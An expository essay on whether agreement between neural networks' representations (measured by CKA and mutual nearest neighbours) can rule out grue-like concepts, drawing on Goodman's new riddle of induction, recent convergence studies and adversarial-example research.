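# Why agreement between neural networks on observed inputs cannot rule out grue-like concepts

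## Goodman's riddle and the claim that neural networks converge

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science that Nelson Goodman raised in 1946 and developed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Goodman pointed out that any set of observations fits many different predicates, which are descriptions such as "is green". Some of these predicates lead to conflicting predictions, and the observations alone do not determine which prediction to trust. His best-known example is the invented colour word "grue".

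The riddle bears on a current debate about artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn to classify images or continue a text by adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit examples. Networks trained separately by different people often end up organising the same inputs in similar ways. Some researchers take this as a sign that the networks have found the same concepts, and that these concepts are ordinary rather than grue-like. Their evidence is a set of similarity scores computed on finite samples, mostly of familiar kinds of input. They are in much the same position as Goodman's gemmologist, who has recorded many green emeralds and wants to know whether the next one will be green.

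### Grue and bleen

*A Query on Confirmation* (Goodman, 1946) gives the earliest version of the riddle, which uses marbles instead of emeralds. Someone draws one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE Day in May 1945. Every marble is red, and one expects the hundredth to be red as well. Goodman introduced a predicate, "S", which is true of a marble if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are therefore both red and S. But the hundredth is drawn after VE Day, so expecting it to be S means expecting it not to be red. Goodman argued that the formal theories of confirmation developed by Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and others gave strong support to both predictions. Yet nobody expects the hundredth marble not to be red, and the theories could not explain why.

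"Grue" came with the 1955 book. The definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets it out, fixes some future time *t*. With its companion "bleen", it comes to this:

- A thing is **grue** if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
- A thing is **bleen** if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is green.

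Take an emerald that a gemmologist examined last year and found to be green. It was examined before *t* and is green, so it is also grue. The same is true of every other emerald in the gemmologist's notebook. The gemmologist could replace "green" with "grue" in every entry, and the entries would all still be true. So if a generalisation gains support from its positive instances, every entry that supports "all emeralds are green" equally supports "all emeralds are grue".

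An emerald first examined after *t* will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. Both predictions rest on the same recorded observations, and at most one can be right. There are also infinitely many other predicates like grue, since any other colour can replace blue in the definition.

| Colour of the stone | Someone examines it before *t* | Nobody examines it before *t* |
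|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

A grue emerald does not change colour at *t*. If it was examined before *t*, it is green and stays green; if it is still in the ground at *t*, it is blue and always was. The hypothesis "all emeralds are grue" therefore means that people happen to dig up the green ones first. Loose definitions encourage the misreading that grue things change colour. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, glosses the word as "green before time t or blue after time t", which sounds like a description of a stone that changes. Goodman later called this reading a common misunderstanding of his book, though he allowed that one can define a colour-changing predicate for momentary stages of things, and that basically the same riddle arises from it.

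### Why the date in the definition does not settle the matter

The natural objection is that "grue" is contrived. Its definition mentions a time, which the definition of "green" doesn't need to do, so a sensible rule would be to reason only with words whose definitions mention no particular time or place. Carnap proposed roughly this rule in 1947.

Goodman's answer was that whether a word mentions a time depends on the words one starts with. Suppose a community learns "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words and later wants to define ours. It would have to write:

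- A thing is **green** if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is bleen.
- A thing is **blue** if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is bleen, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is grue.

The table shows that both definitions hold, since the green row has grue on the left and bleen on the right. In this community's language, the definition of "green" mentions a date, and a forecast that emeralds will stay green looks like a forecast that they will change from grue to bleen. Whether a predicate seems strange in this way therefore depends on the vocabulary. Because the two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no test of grammar or meaning can separate the good predicates from the bad.

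Some philosophers think Goodman gave up too early. Richard Swinburne objected that a person can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but must know the date to tell whether it is grue, whichever word is defined in terms of the other. For creatures with eyes like ours, this is a real difference in how people check whether each word applies, but inferring the colour of the next emerald from it requires a further argument.

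The riddle also does not need to refer to time. In the 1946 paper, Goodman restated the marble example without any order of events. He let "S" be true of a marble if it is red and is not marble number 100, or if it is not red and is marble number 100. The ninety-nine red marbles already examined still satisfy "S". Any feature that happens to divide the examined cases from the rest can replace the date. This matters for neural networks because the inputs researchers have tested seldom differ from the untested ones by date. The difference may instead be a kind of image, a language, or a combination of features that no test contained.

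A predicate is *projectible* if finding that it holds in some cases is a reason to expect it to hold in further ones. "Conducts electricity" is projectible for copper, because finding that one piece conducts is a reason to expect the same of the next. "Is a third son" is not projectible for the men in a room, since finding that one man is a third son is no reason to expect that his neighbour is too. Goodman's puzzle is how to distinguish projectible predicates from others in general. He proposed favouring the predicates that people have projected most often in the past.

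The *extension* of a predicate is the set of all things it applies to, whether or not anyone has observed them. The extension of "emerald" includes stones that nobody will ever dig up. "Green" and "grue" apply to the same stones in the notebook, but they have different extensions because they apply to different stones outside it.

### Representations, encoders and readouts

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, called a vector, and outputs another. The *representation* of an input is the vector at a chosen layer. For example, a photograph of an apple enters the network as pixel values, and some layers later it is represented by perhaps a thousand numbers. Mathematically, a representation is a function *f* that assigns a vector *f*(*x*) to each input *x*. Inputs that the network treats as similar get vectors that are close together.

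Everything up to that layer is the *encoder*. Everything after it, which turns the vector into an output such as "apple", is the *readout*. Where the encoder ends and the readout begins depends on which layer one chooses. In a technique called model stitching, researchers take the early layers of one network, add a simple connecting layer, and attach the later layers of another network. If the hybrid still performs well, the second network's readout can evidently use the first network's vectors. Other researchers have joined an encoder trained on English text to a readout trained on French.

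Inputs are *in-distribution* when they come from the same kinds of sources, in similar proportions, as the examples the network trained on. For a network trained on daytime photographs of streets, another such photograph is in-distribution and a chest X-ray is not. The distinction matters because researchers can only examine a network's representation by running the network on particular inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that their measurements reflect both the trained model and the data they run it on. A score comparing two networks on photographs of kitchens and beaches therefore depends on those photographs as well as on the networks.

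### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known statement of convergence is a position paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect the convergence to grow as networks become larger and train on more data and more varied tasks. The name alludes to Plato's cave. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover whatever casts them.

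Their own evidence comes mainly from two comparisons. In the first, they ran 78 vision models on photographs of places and compared which photographs each model put close together. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak models did. In the second, they gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared the two kinds of model in the same way. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

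Later work supports a narrower version of the finding. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for the fact that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to convergence. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for scores that compare the whole pattern of similarities, but survived for scores that compare only which inputs are close neighbours. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models still holds for newer models, provided the captions are clean and informative. That agreement remains well below the agreement between two vision models or two language models.

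Researchers also disagree about what the convergence would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but says this does not justify concluding that they capture a fundamental level of reality, since some of the shared structure may exist only because all the data come from human conditions on Earth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) more modestly suggests that networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Goodman's problem arises even on this reading, without any Platonic claim, because we can still ask what a shared model of past observations implies about cases outside them.

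### From similar scores to ordinary concepts

The inference under examination runs as follows:

1. Networks score as similar on the inputs that researchers use to compare them.
2. So the networks share concepts.
3. So those concepts are not grue-like.

A concept is *grue-like* if it applies to exactly the same observed inputs as some reference concept, such as the human concept of an apple, but differs from it according to a rule on unobserved inputs.

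This argument is a reconstruction, since people who find the reasoning attractive usually speak of "natural" or "human" concepts and rarely mention grue. The idea predates the Platonic paper. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a widespread narrative in machine learning that networks succeed because they develop the right concepts, and finds the evidence for it mixed. The idea also has practical implications for AI safety. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, discusses the related conjecture that very different minds, given the same world, will settle on roughly the same concepts. It argues that if this is true even of superintelligent systems, people could in principle read such a system's concepts and perhaps edit its goals. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the same forum, describes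 this hope at length in order to argue against it. Its main objection is that the networks have all learned from a world that humans measured and selected, so their agreement may reflect that selection.

Goodman's riddle suggests a different objection, which would stand even if the training data were a perfectly neutral sample of the world. The similar scores may be genuine, and the networks may share concepts in the sense that they sort the compared inputs in much the same way. But that gives little reason to think the concepts are not grue-like. Two people who both mean grue by "green" will agree about every emerald, and someone who means green by it will agree with them about every emerald observed so far.

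The step would not be rescued by taking "share concepts" in a stronger sense, which requires the networks' concepts to have the same extension over all inputs, observed or not. The argument would then fail earlier, because similarity on a sample does not establish that the networks share concepts in this sense. Even if they did, a concept they share could be grue-like.

Image classifiers mostly call an apple an apple, as people do. But *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how someone can search for a faint pattern of noise that, when added to the picture, makes the classifier confidently answer "toaster", while a person still sees an apple. The example shows that agreement on ordinary photographs, however extensive, is compatible with sharp disagreement on slightly altered ones. It does not show that two networks with similar scores will disagree on new inputs, because it compares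 a network with a human and the altered picture comes from a deliberate search. To conclude from similar scores that networks converge, one still needs a *bridging premise*, a further assumption that connects agreement on observed inputs with agreement on the rest and that the scores do not themselves measure.

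## What the two standard similarity scores measure

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from two scores, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN). Both compare how each network relates inputs to one another, because the representations cannot be compared number by number. The fiftieth number in one network's representation has no particular relation to the fiftieth in another's, and the two vectors may differ in length. But if network A places a photograph of an apple closer to one of a pear than to one of a bus, researchers can check whether network B does too.

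### CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA as a way to compare networks. The usual version is linear CKA.

1. Run both networks on the same *n* inputs. Write A's representations as a table *X*, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and B's as a table *Y*. The tables have equally many rows but may differ in their number of columns.
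2. Subtract from each column its average, so that every neuron's activations average zero over the sample.
3. For every pair of inputs, take the dot product of their two rows in *X*, which means multiplying the rows number by number and adding up. The result is large when both inputs move the activations away from the average in the same direction. These *n* × *n* similarities form a table *K*. The same step applied to *Y* gives a table *L*.
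4. Multiply each entry of *K* by the matching entry of *L*, and add up the products. The sum is large when the pairs that are similar in A are also similar in B.
5. Divide by the overall size of the two tables, which puts the score between 0 and 1.

As a formula, with each sum running over all pairs of inputs *i* and *j*:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

Comparing neurons instead of inputs gives the same number. The formula is then ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖), where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each representation is a single number for each input, *x* in one network and *y* in the other, the formula becomes (Σ*xy*)² / (Σ*x*² Σ*y*²), which is the square of the correlation coefficient. Linear CKA extends this squared correlation to representations made of many numbers.

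Rotating all of a network's vectors together, multiplying them all by the same constant, or reordering the neurons does not change the network's CKA with another network. Stretching the vectors along only one direction does change it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a score unaffected by every reversible linear change cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as the sample has inputs, which is common in practice.

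A low CKA does not show that two networks would ever classify anything differently. Suppose someone stretches the activations of one layer along some directions and undoes the stretch in the weights of the next layer. The altered network would give the same output as the original for every input, yet the CKA between the original and stretched layers could be well below 1.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" reports that CKA matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, where older scores failed. It also reports that networks trained on different data sets had similar early layers but not similar later ones.

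### Mutual nearest neighbours

The other score uses much less of the information in the vectors. Choose a small number *k*. For each input *i*, list the *k* other inputs whose vectors lie closest to it in network A, and call this list *N*ᴬ(*i*). Make the corresponding list *N*ᴮ(*i*) for network B. Count the inputs that appear on both lists, divide by *k*, and average over all *n* inputs:

mKNN = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

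The score is 1 if every input has the same *k* neighbours in both networks, and 0 if no input has any neighbour in common. If the lists in B were unrelated to those in A, the expected score would be *k*/(*n* − 1). Before finding neighbours, researchers usually cap extreme activations and scale every vector to length one, so closeness depends only on the angle between vectors.

Neither mKNN nor CKA changes under rotation or uniform scaling. mKNN also stays the same under any distortion that preserves, for each input, the order of the other inputs from nearest to farthest. If one network spreads its vectors evenly and another squeezes the distant ones together without changing that order, their mKNN score is still 1, but their CKA score can be lower. The order within each list of nearest neighbours doesn't affect mKNN either, so an input whose three nearest neighbours are *a*, *b* and *c* in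 one network and *c*, *a* and *b* in the other counts as a full match.

### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are six photographs (two of apples, two of pears and two of buses), and each network represents each photograph with a single number.

| | Apple 1 | Apple 2 | Pear 1 | Pear 2 | Bus 1 | Bus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

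With *k* = 1, each photograph has one nearest neighbour, which in both networks is the other photograph of the same kind of thing. All six lists match, so mKNN is 1. Distance here is the absolute difference between the unscaled numbers, since scaling to length one would make all the positive numbers equal.

To compute CKA, we first subtract the average, which is 10.5 in both networks. The squares of the results add up to 401.5 in each network, and the products of the two networks' results for each photograph add up to 201.5. The correlation is 201.5 / 401.5, or about 0.50, and CKA is its square, about 0.25. Assigning B's six numbers to the photographs at random would give an average CKA of 0.20, so 0.25 is hardly better than chance.

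Both scores are correct. Each photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the three groups are arranged differently. In A the pears lie between the apples and the buses, while in B the buses lie between the apples and the pears. The mKNN score also depends on *k*, the number of neighbours compared. With *k* = 2 it drops to 0.5, because each photograph's second-nearest neighbour differs between the networks. With *k* = 5 it returns to 1, because there are only five other photographs and all of them count as neighbours.

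The scores can also differ in the opposite direction, with CKA high and mKNN low. Suppose eight inputs have the values 0, 1, 3, 4, 100, 101, 103, 104 in one network and 0, 3, 1, 4, 100, 103, 101, 104 in another. Both networks have a large gap between the first four inputs and the last four, but the second network swaps the middle two inputs in each group. CKA is about 0.999, but no input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so mKNN with *k* = 1 is 0. A report that two networks "agree" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score was used and, for mKNN, the value of *k*.

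### The measurements behind the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind, and then switched to mKNN. They argued that CKA is too strict for the purpose because it counts every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. For example, it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how unlike an orange and Bill Gates are. They also tried a hybrid score that restricts CKA's sum to near neighbours, and the upward trend became clearer as they shrank the neighbourhood. This is a reasonable defence of mKNN, but their main result therefore concerns neighbours rather than the whole arrangement of inputs, and they chose mKNN after seeing the weak trend with CKA.

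The comparison among vision models used 1,000 images from Places-365, with *k* = 10. The 78 models included one with random, untrained weights and dozens of small ones trained on separate image collections, some of them synthetic. This variety among the weak models may partly explain why they didn't resemble one another while the strong models did.

The comparison between vision and language used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, again with *k* = 10. The language models came mainly from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The final score for each pair of models is the highest across all pairs of layers, because nobody knew in advance which layer of a language model to compare with which layer of a vision model.

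The highest score for any pair of models was about 0.16. On average, then, an image and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours, whereas unrelated representations would share about one neighbour in a hundred. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement reduced by noise or poor agreement with major differences still unexplained.

### Correcting for the size of the models

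Two features of this procedure give large models an advantage in similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* how each can raise a score even when the models' representations have not converged.

The first is width, the number of neurons in a layer. With many neurons and few inputs, even unrelated representations get a CKA well above zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance level as √(*P*ᴬ*P*ᴮ) / (*n* − 1), where *P* is roughly the number of directions along which a network's vectors vary. In the six-photograph example, both values of *P* are 1, so the chance level is 0.20. For two layers of 1,024 neurons containing independent noise, compared on 1,024 inputs, each *P* is about 512, so the expected CKA is about one half. Trained networks vary along fewer directions than noise does, but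 the chance level still rises with the number of directions. The chance level for mKNN does not depend on width.

Depth also tends to raise the highest score found in a search over layers, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. A model with 24 layers and another with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above a typical one.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They assigned the captions to the images at random and repeated the calculation, including the search for the best layers. After 200 shuffles, they set a threshold that about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then counted only the part of the real score above the threshold, rescaled so that perfect agreement still scores 1. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.20.

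They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They therefore narrowed the Platonic claim to one about which inputs are neighbours, and called this narrower version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

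Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself may have produced part of this contrast. The layer with the highest chance level can largely determine the threshold, and if that level grows with model size faster than the raw score does, the correction can erase or reverse a real trend. In the LLaMA family, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 before correction to −0.85 after it. In the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the trend barely changed. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction in all four families they examined. They conclude that whether the larger arrangement of inputs is also converging remains an open question. Two of the four families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend, so their result mainly casts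 doubt on the earlier conclusion and does less to establish the opposite one.

Seemingly minor choices can matter as much. Shi and colleagues also left out the step that caps extreme activations and compared the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models with vision models. With the same models and inputs as before, CKA and mKNN both fell with model size instead of rising.

### Enlarging the set of inputs

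The correction for chance doesn't address the small size of the original sample, which had only 1,024 images. In a small set, two models may match an image to the same neighbour because no better match is available. If the set contains only two cars, each model will probably pair them. With thousands more cars, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car seen from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption that mentions the same make.

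In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the original 1,024 images and captions as the starting points and enlarged the pool from which each model could draw neighbours.

| Pool of possible neighbours | mKNN, *k* = 1 | mKNN, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions | 0.058 | 0.135 |
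| 15 million web images with captions | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The scores on the larger pool are still far above chance, but the two models share almost no close neighbours. Many of the matches that remained in the larger pools were near-duplicate images that the researchers had failed to remove. Longer and more detailed captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the pool grew.

The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept *k* at one hundredth of the pool as the pool grew. Ten neighbours are roughly the nearest 1 per cent of a pool of 1,024, but less than a millionth of a pool of 15 million. The original measurement therefore showed that the models agree on broad groupings, but gave little evidence about whether they agree on finer ones.

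Shi and colleagues accept the measurement but attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale, because a fixed *k* tests finer distinctions as the pool grows. When they raised the number of images from 256 to 16,384 with *k* = 10, the typical score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the score between language models that differed only in their random starting point hardly fell. Pairs of models of the same kind also kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools that Koepke and colleagues used. A larger pool is therefore a harder test, which networks can still pass if they share fine structure, but vision and language models mostly fail it.

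The claim that stronger language models agree more with vision models is also less certain on larger image sets. With *k* fixed at 10, the trend disappeared when the pool reached a million images, but it returned when *k* was one hundredth of the pool. Even on the original 1,024 images, Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models agreed with vision models less than the earlier trend predicted when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used text prediction or common-sense questions instead.

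### Neighbours and distances

If neither score simply measures "similarity", we can ask which parts of their structure two networks share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates two questions that earlier comparisons had treated as one: whether the networks agree on which inputs are related, and whether they agree on how far apart those inputs are.

To look beyond small neighbourhoods, the paper also used a spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks' trees have in common. Across the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap rose and fell almost exactly with mKNN (a rank correlation of 0.968), and the paper concluded that convergence extends to the overall arrangement. Shi and colleagues point out that a spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. They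 found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the networks shared. The tree score therefore measures largely the same thing as mKNN with *k* = 1, so a close match between the two scores is weak evidence of convergence on a larger scale.

The result about distances is firmer. The test kept the shared neighbours but, after putting the distances on a common scale, gave each neighbour less weight the more its distance differed between the networks. At a lenient setting, where a neighbour twice as far away in one network as in the other still counts for half, the networks kept about 86 per cent of their agreement. At a strict setting, where a 1 per cent difference cuts a neighbour's weight to about a third, they kept less than 6 per cent. Agreement also grew less with model size as the test became stricter. This fits what Gröger and colleagues found when they tested local distances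 separately from neighbours.

CKA can also be high when two models disagree a good deal. Koepke and colleagues compared a vision model and a language model on photographs of everyday objects with long captions, and found that three directions of variation accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. Adding the remaining directions, which hold most of the finer detail, lowered the rank correlation between the two models' distances from 0.75 to 0.55 but changed CKA by only 0.01. The finer detail was not noise, since two vision models, or two language models, agreed on it well.

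After these corrections, vision and language models therefore agree mostly on broad groupings of inputs and on which inputs are near each other. Models of the same kind agree on much more. But even a perfect score would leave Goodman's question open, because the score is computed only from observed inputs.

### What goes into a score

Both scores are calculated entirely from two lists of vectors, one for each network, with one vector for each sampled input. These vectors fill the tables *K* and *L* in CKA and determine the lists of neighbours in mKNN. The researcher's choice of layer, *k* and how to prepare the activations affects the calculation but adds no information about inputs outside the sample. The corrections for chance add none either, because they reshuffle the same vectors. Enlarging the pool to 15 million images adds information only about those images.

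Both scores compare how two networks arrange photographs. Neither formula includes the readout, so the scores do not show which photographs either network would label "apple". The networks' weights affect the scores only through how the networks respond to the sampled inputs.

If the inputs are a random sample from some source, a score can also estimate what the score would be on further samples from the same source. Kornblith and colleagues cite a proof that the main ingredient of CKA approaches its true value for the source as the sample grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. How well the estimate holds depends on how the researchers drew the inputs, which the score does not measure. The score is calculated only from the two networks' representations of the sampled inputs, so it would be the same whatever vectors the networks assigned to inputs outside the sample.

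## What counts as a grue-like concept in a neural network

A network may treat inputs outside the sample in many unexpected ways, and only some of them resemble grue. To tell which, we first need something in the network that corresponds to a predicate. A natural candidate is an encoder with a readout that outputs yes or no, for example depending on whether a photograph shows an apple. The weights determine the output for every possible array of pixels, including those the network will never receive. The concept's extension is the set of inputs for which the output is yes. This set is definite, but nobody could list it, because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms.

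### Applying the definition to a network

A network's concept has a *grue-like extension* if it matches a reference concept on every observed input but differs from it on some unobserved inputs according to a rule, meaning a condition that one can state without listing the inputs. Suppose a test set contains only photographs in ordinary light, and a network's "apple" concept applies to apples in ordinary photographs but to pears in infrared ones. Nobody could discover this from the test set, but anyone who knew the rule could predict whether the concept would apply to a new infrared photograph. Real classifiers also get some ordinary photographs wrong, so in practice the definition has to allow for a few scattered mistakes on observed inputs.

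Whether an extension is grue-like depends on which inputs have been observed. A network might agree with people on every photograph in a test set but classify infrared photographs differently. Its extension is grue-like if the test set contains no infrared photographs. Once researchers add some, the network disagrees with people about observed inputs, so its extension no longer counts as grue-like.

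The rule may also be simple in the network's own vocabulary. Let *g* be 1 for green things and −1 for blue ones, and let *s* be 1 for things examined before *t* and −1 for all others. The product *gs* is 1 for grue things and −1 for bleen things. A network with one neuron for *g* and another for *s* has to multiply them to get grue. But if a network has neurons for *gs* and *s* instead, grue is a basic concept and the network has to multiply the two to get green, because *gs* × *s* = *g*. For an image classifier, *s* would have to be something detectable in the picture, such as infrared light. Whether training tends to produce one vocabulary or the other is a separate question.

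### Noise, vagueness and error

If the network answered at random on infrared photographs, its answers would be noise, because knowing half of them would not help predict the other half. Retraining the network from a different random starting point would probably change which photographs it got wrong.

Vagueness is also different from being grue-like. People hesitate over whether a half-eaten core is still an apple, so there is no settled answer for the network's concept to differ from. Grue has no borderline cases beyond those that green and blue already have. Anyone who knows a stone's colour and the date it was first examined can tell whether it is grue.

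If a network misclassifies one photograph of an apple in deep shade, and no rule connects this mistake to others, it has simply made an error. Systematic mistakes are harder to classify. The infrared network might have the ordinary concept of an apple and misapply it to infrared photographs, or it might have a different concept and apply it correctly. Its answers would be the same either way. The definition above counts this case as grue-like because it concerns only which inputs get a yes. Deciding whether the network is making a mistake also requires an account of what its internal states represent.

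### Adversarial examples

Buckner recounts that alterations designed to fool one network, for example into labeling an apple "toaster", often fooled others too, even producing the same wrong label. These adversarial examples had at first looked like the result of noise, and researchers had expected each one to exploit the quirks of a particular network.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation for why adversarial attacks work. They trained networks only on adversarially altered images, and these networks classified new, unaltered photographs well. They also trained networks on images from which they had removed the patterns that make the attacks possible. These networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Networks therefore seem to rely on faint patterns, known as *non-robust features*, that people cannot recognise but that help predict the right label.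 Buckner reports that several sceptical research groups tried to rebut these findings but instead replicated and extended them.

On this account, adversarial examples fit the definition. The networks mostly label ordinary photographs as we do, but their labels differ from ours according to a rule, because they respond to the faint pattern wherever it occurs, even when an attacker has added it to a picture of something else. Separate networks would be unlikely to give the same wrong label if their errors were random.

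But the likeness to grue is incomplete. Predictions based on grue fail with the first emerald after *t*, whereas a network that relies on the faint pattern keeps doing well on new natural photographs and fails mainly when someone has altered an image to separate the pattern from the object. Buckner uses this difference to reconsider W. V. Quine's 1969 answer to Goodman. Quine suggested that green things seem alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust the predicates that seem natural to us, but it doesn't show that predicates which seem unnatural will fail.

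Buckner leaves open whether the networks have discovered real features that people miss. This is a serious possibility, since birds with an extra type of colour receptor see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. But a pattern can also predict well because it is an *artifact*, a by-product of how an instrument processes its input. A lens flare, for example, indicates where the light source is, although the lens produced the flare. Buckner suggests checking whether intervening on the pattern changes anything in the world, and whether very different methods detect the same pattern. Agreement between networks could provide the second kind of check, but a weak one if the networks share whatever produces the artifact, just as two cameras with the same kind of lens would both record flares.

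People may also be more like networks here than the apple and toaster examples suggest. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at images that seemed meaningless and guessed which labels a computer had given them. For most of the images, they did much better than chance. Zhou and Firestone proposed that networks capture what things look like to people but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is. If so, on some adversarial examples, networks differ from people more in judgement than in perception.

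### Autumn leaves

A predicate of grue's form can be the right one to project. Briggs (2015), in *The Problem of Grue Isn't*, gives the example of a leaf that turns from green to red on a certain date. Someone who has watched a maple from May to September has seen only green leaves. "Green before mid-October and red afterwards" fits those observations as well as "green" does, and it predicts the later colour better. Unlike a grue emerald, the leaf changes colour, so the example matches the version of the riddle about momentary stages of things, which Goodman also accepted.

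Briggs explains the difference between leaves and emeralds by what we know about the causes of their color. We expect emeralds to stay green because we expect whatever makes them green to continue, and we know of nothing that would turn them blue. We do know of something that makes leaves change color. Contrary to what Briggs thinks, this doesn't fully solve the riddle, because we learned about the causes from earlier observations, and we can ask why we projected one description of those causes instead of another. But he is right that a predicate's form doesn't make it a bad one. A network that predicts green leaves will change color in October may be right, even if someone who has never seen an autumn would expect them to stay green.

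### Three comparisons

When people say that networks "converge", they may mean that networks agree with each other, with human concepts, or with the world. The previous section covered agreement between networks. Other studies use much the same method to compare networks with people or animals. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares vision networks with human brain scans, macaque brain recordings and people's judgements of similarity. It measures how much each system's responses to every pair of images differ, then checks whether two systems rank the pairs in the same order. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a study by Du and colleagues of 4.7 million judgements, made by people and two AI models, about which object in a group is the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects, and the models'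 arrangement of the objects closely resembled the human one.

Studies like these give more direct evidence about whether a network has human concepts than a CKA score between two networks does. But their results still cover only a finite set of images or objects that the experimenters chose.

We can compare a concept with the world by checking whether the things it groups together continue to behave alike. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, distinguished *abundant* properties, which can be "gruesomely gerrymandered", from a much smaller set of *sparse* ones. Only sharing sparse properties makes things alike. If Lewis was right, whether a network's concepts match the sparse properties does not depend on which concepts people or other networks use. Some human concepts, including "green", do not match them closely. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory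 of Meaning* observes that we project colours easily, yet colours play no central part in the laws of nature and do not make for much objective similarity.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats the riddle as mainly a problem about the world. If we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should expect clumsy descriptions or wrong predictions, and we can't tell which concepts those are by analyzing language alone. It seems we can't tell by only comparing networks with each other, either.

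The cases so far give different results under the three comparisons:

| Case | Between networks | With people | With the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the infrared network | Agree on every input | Disagree about infrared photographs | Call infrared pears apples |
| Networks that rely on faint patterns | Often agree, even on altered images | Disagree about altered images | Predict labels of natural images well |
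| Networks that expect red leaves in October | Agree | Disagree with someone who knows only summer | Right about the leaves |

The copies in the first row assign the same vector and give the same answer to every possible input, so their CKA and mKNN would be 1 even on a sample full of infrared photographs. Yet both have a concept that is grue-like by human standards, so agreement between networks does not by itself rule out such concepts. If two research groups had arrived at that network independently, the match would need an explanation, but both networks would still be wrong about pears.

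### Which respects a score names

CKA and mKNN are similarity scores, and Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar is empty until one specifies in what respect. He wrote that "is similar to" functions as "little more than a blank to be filled".

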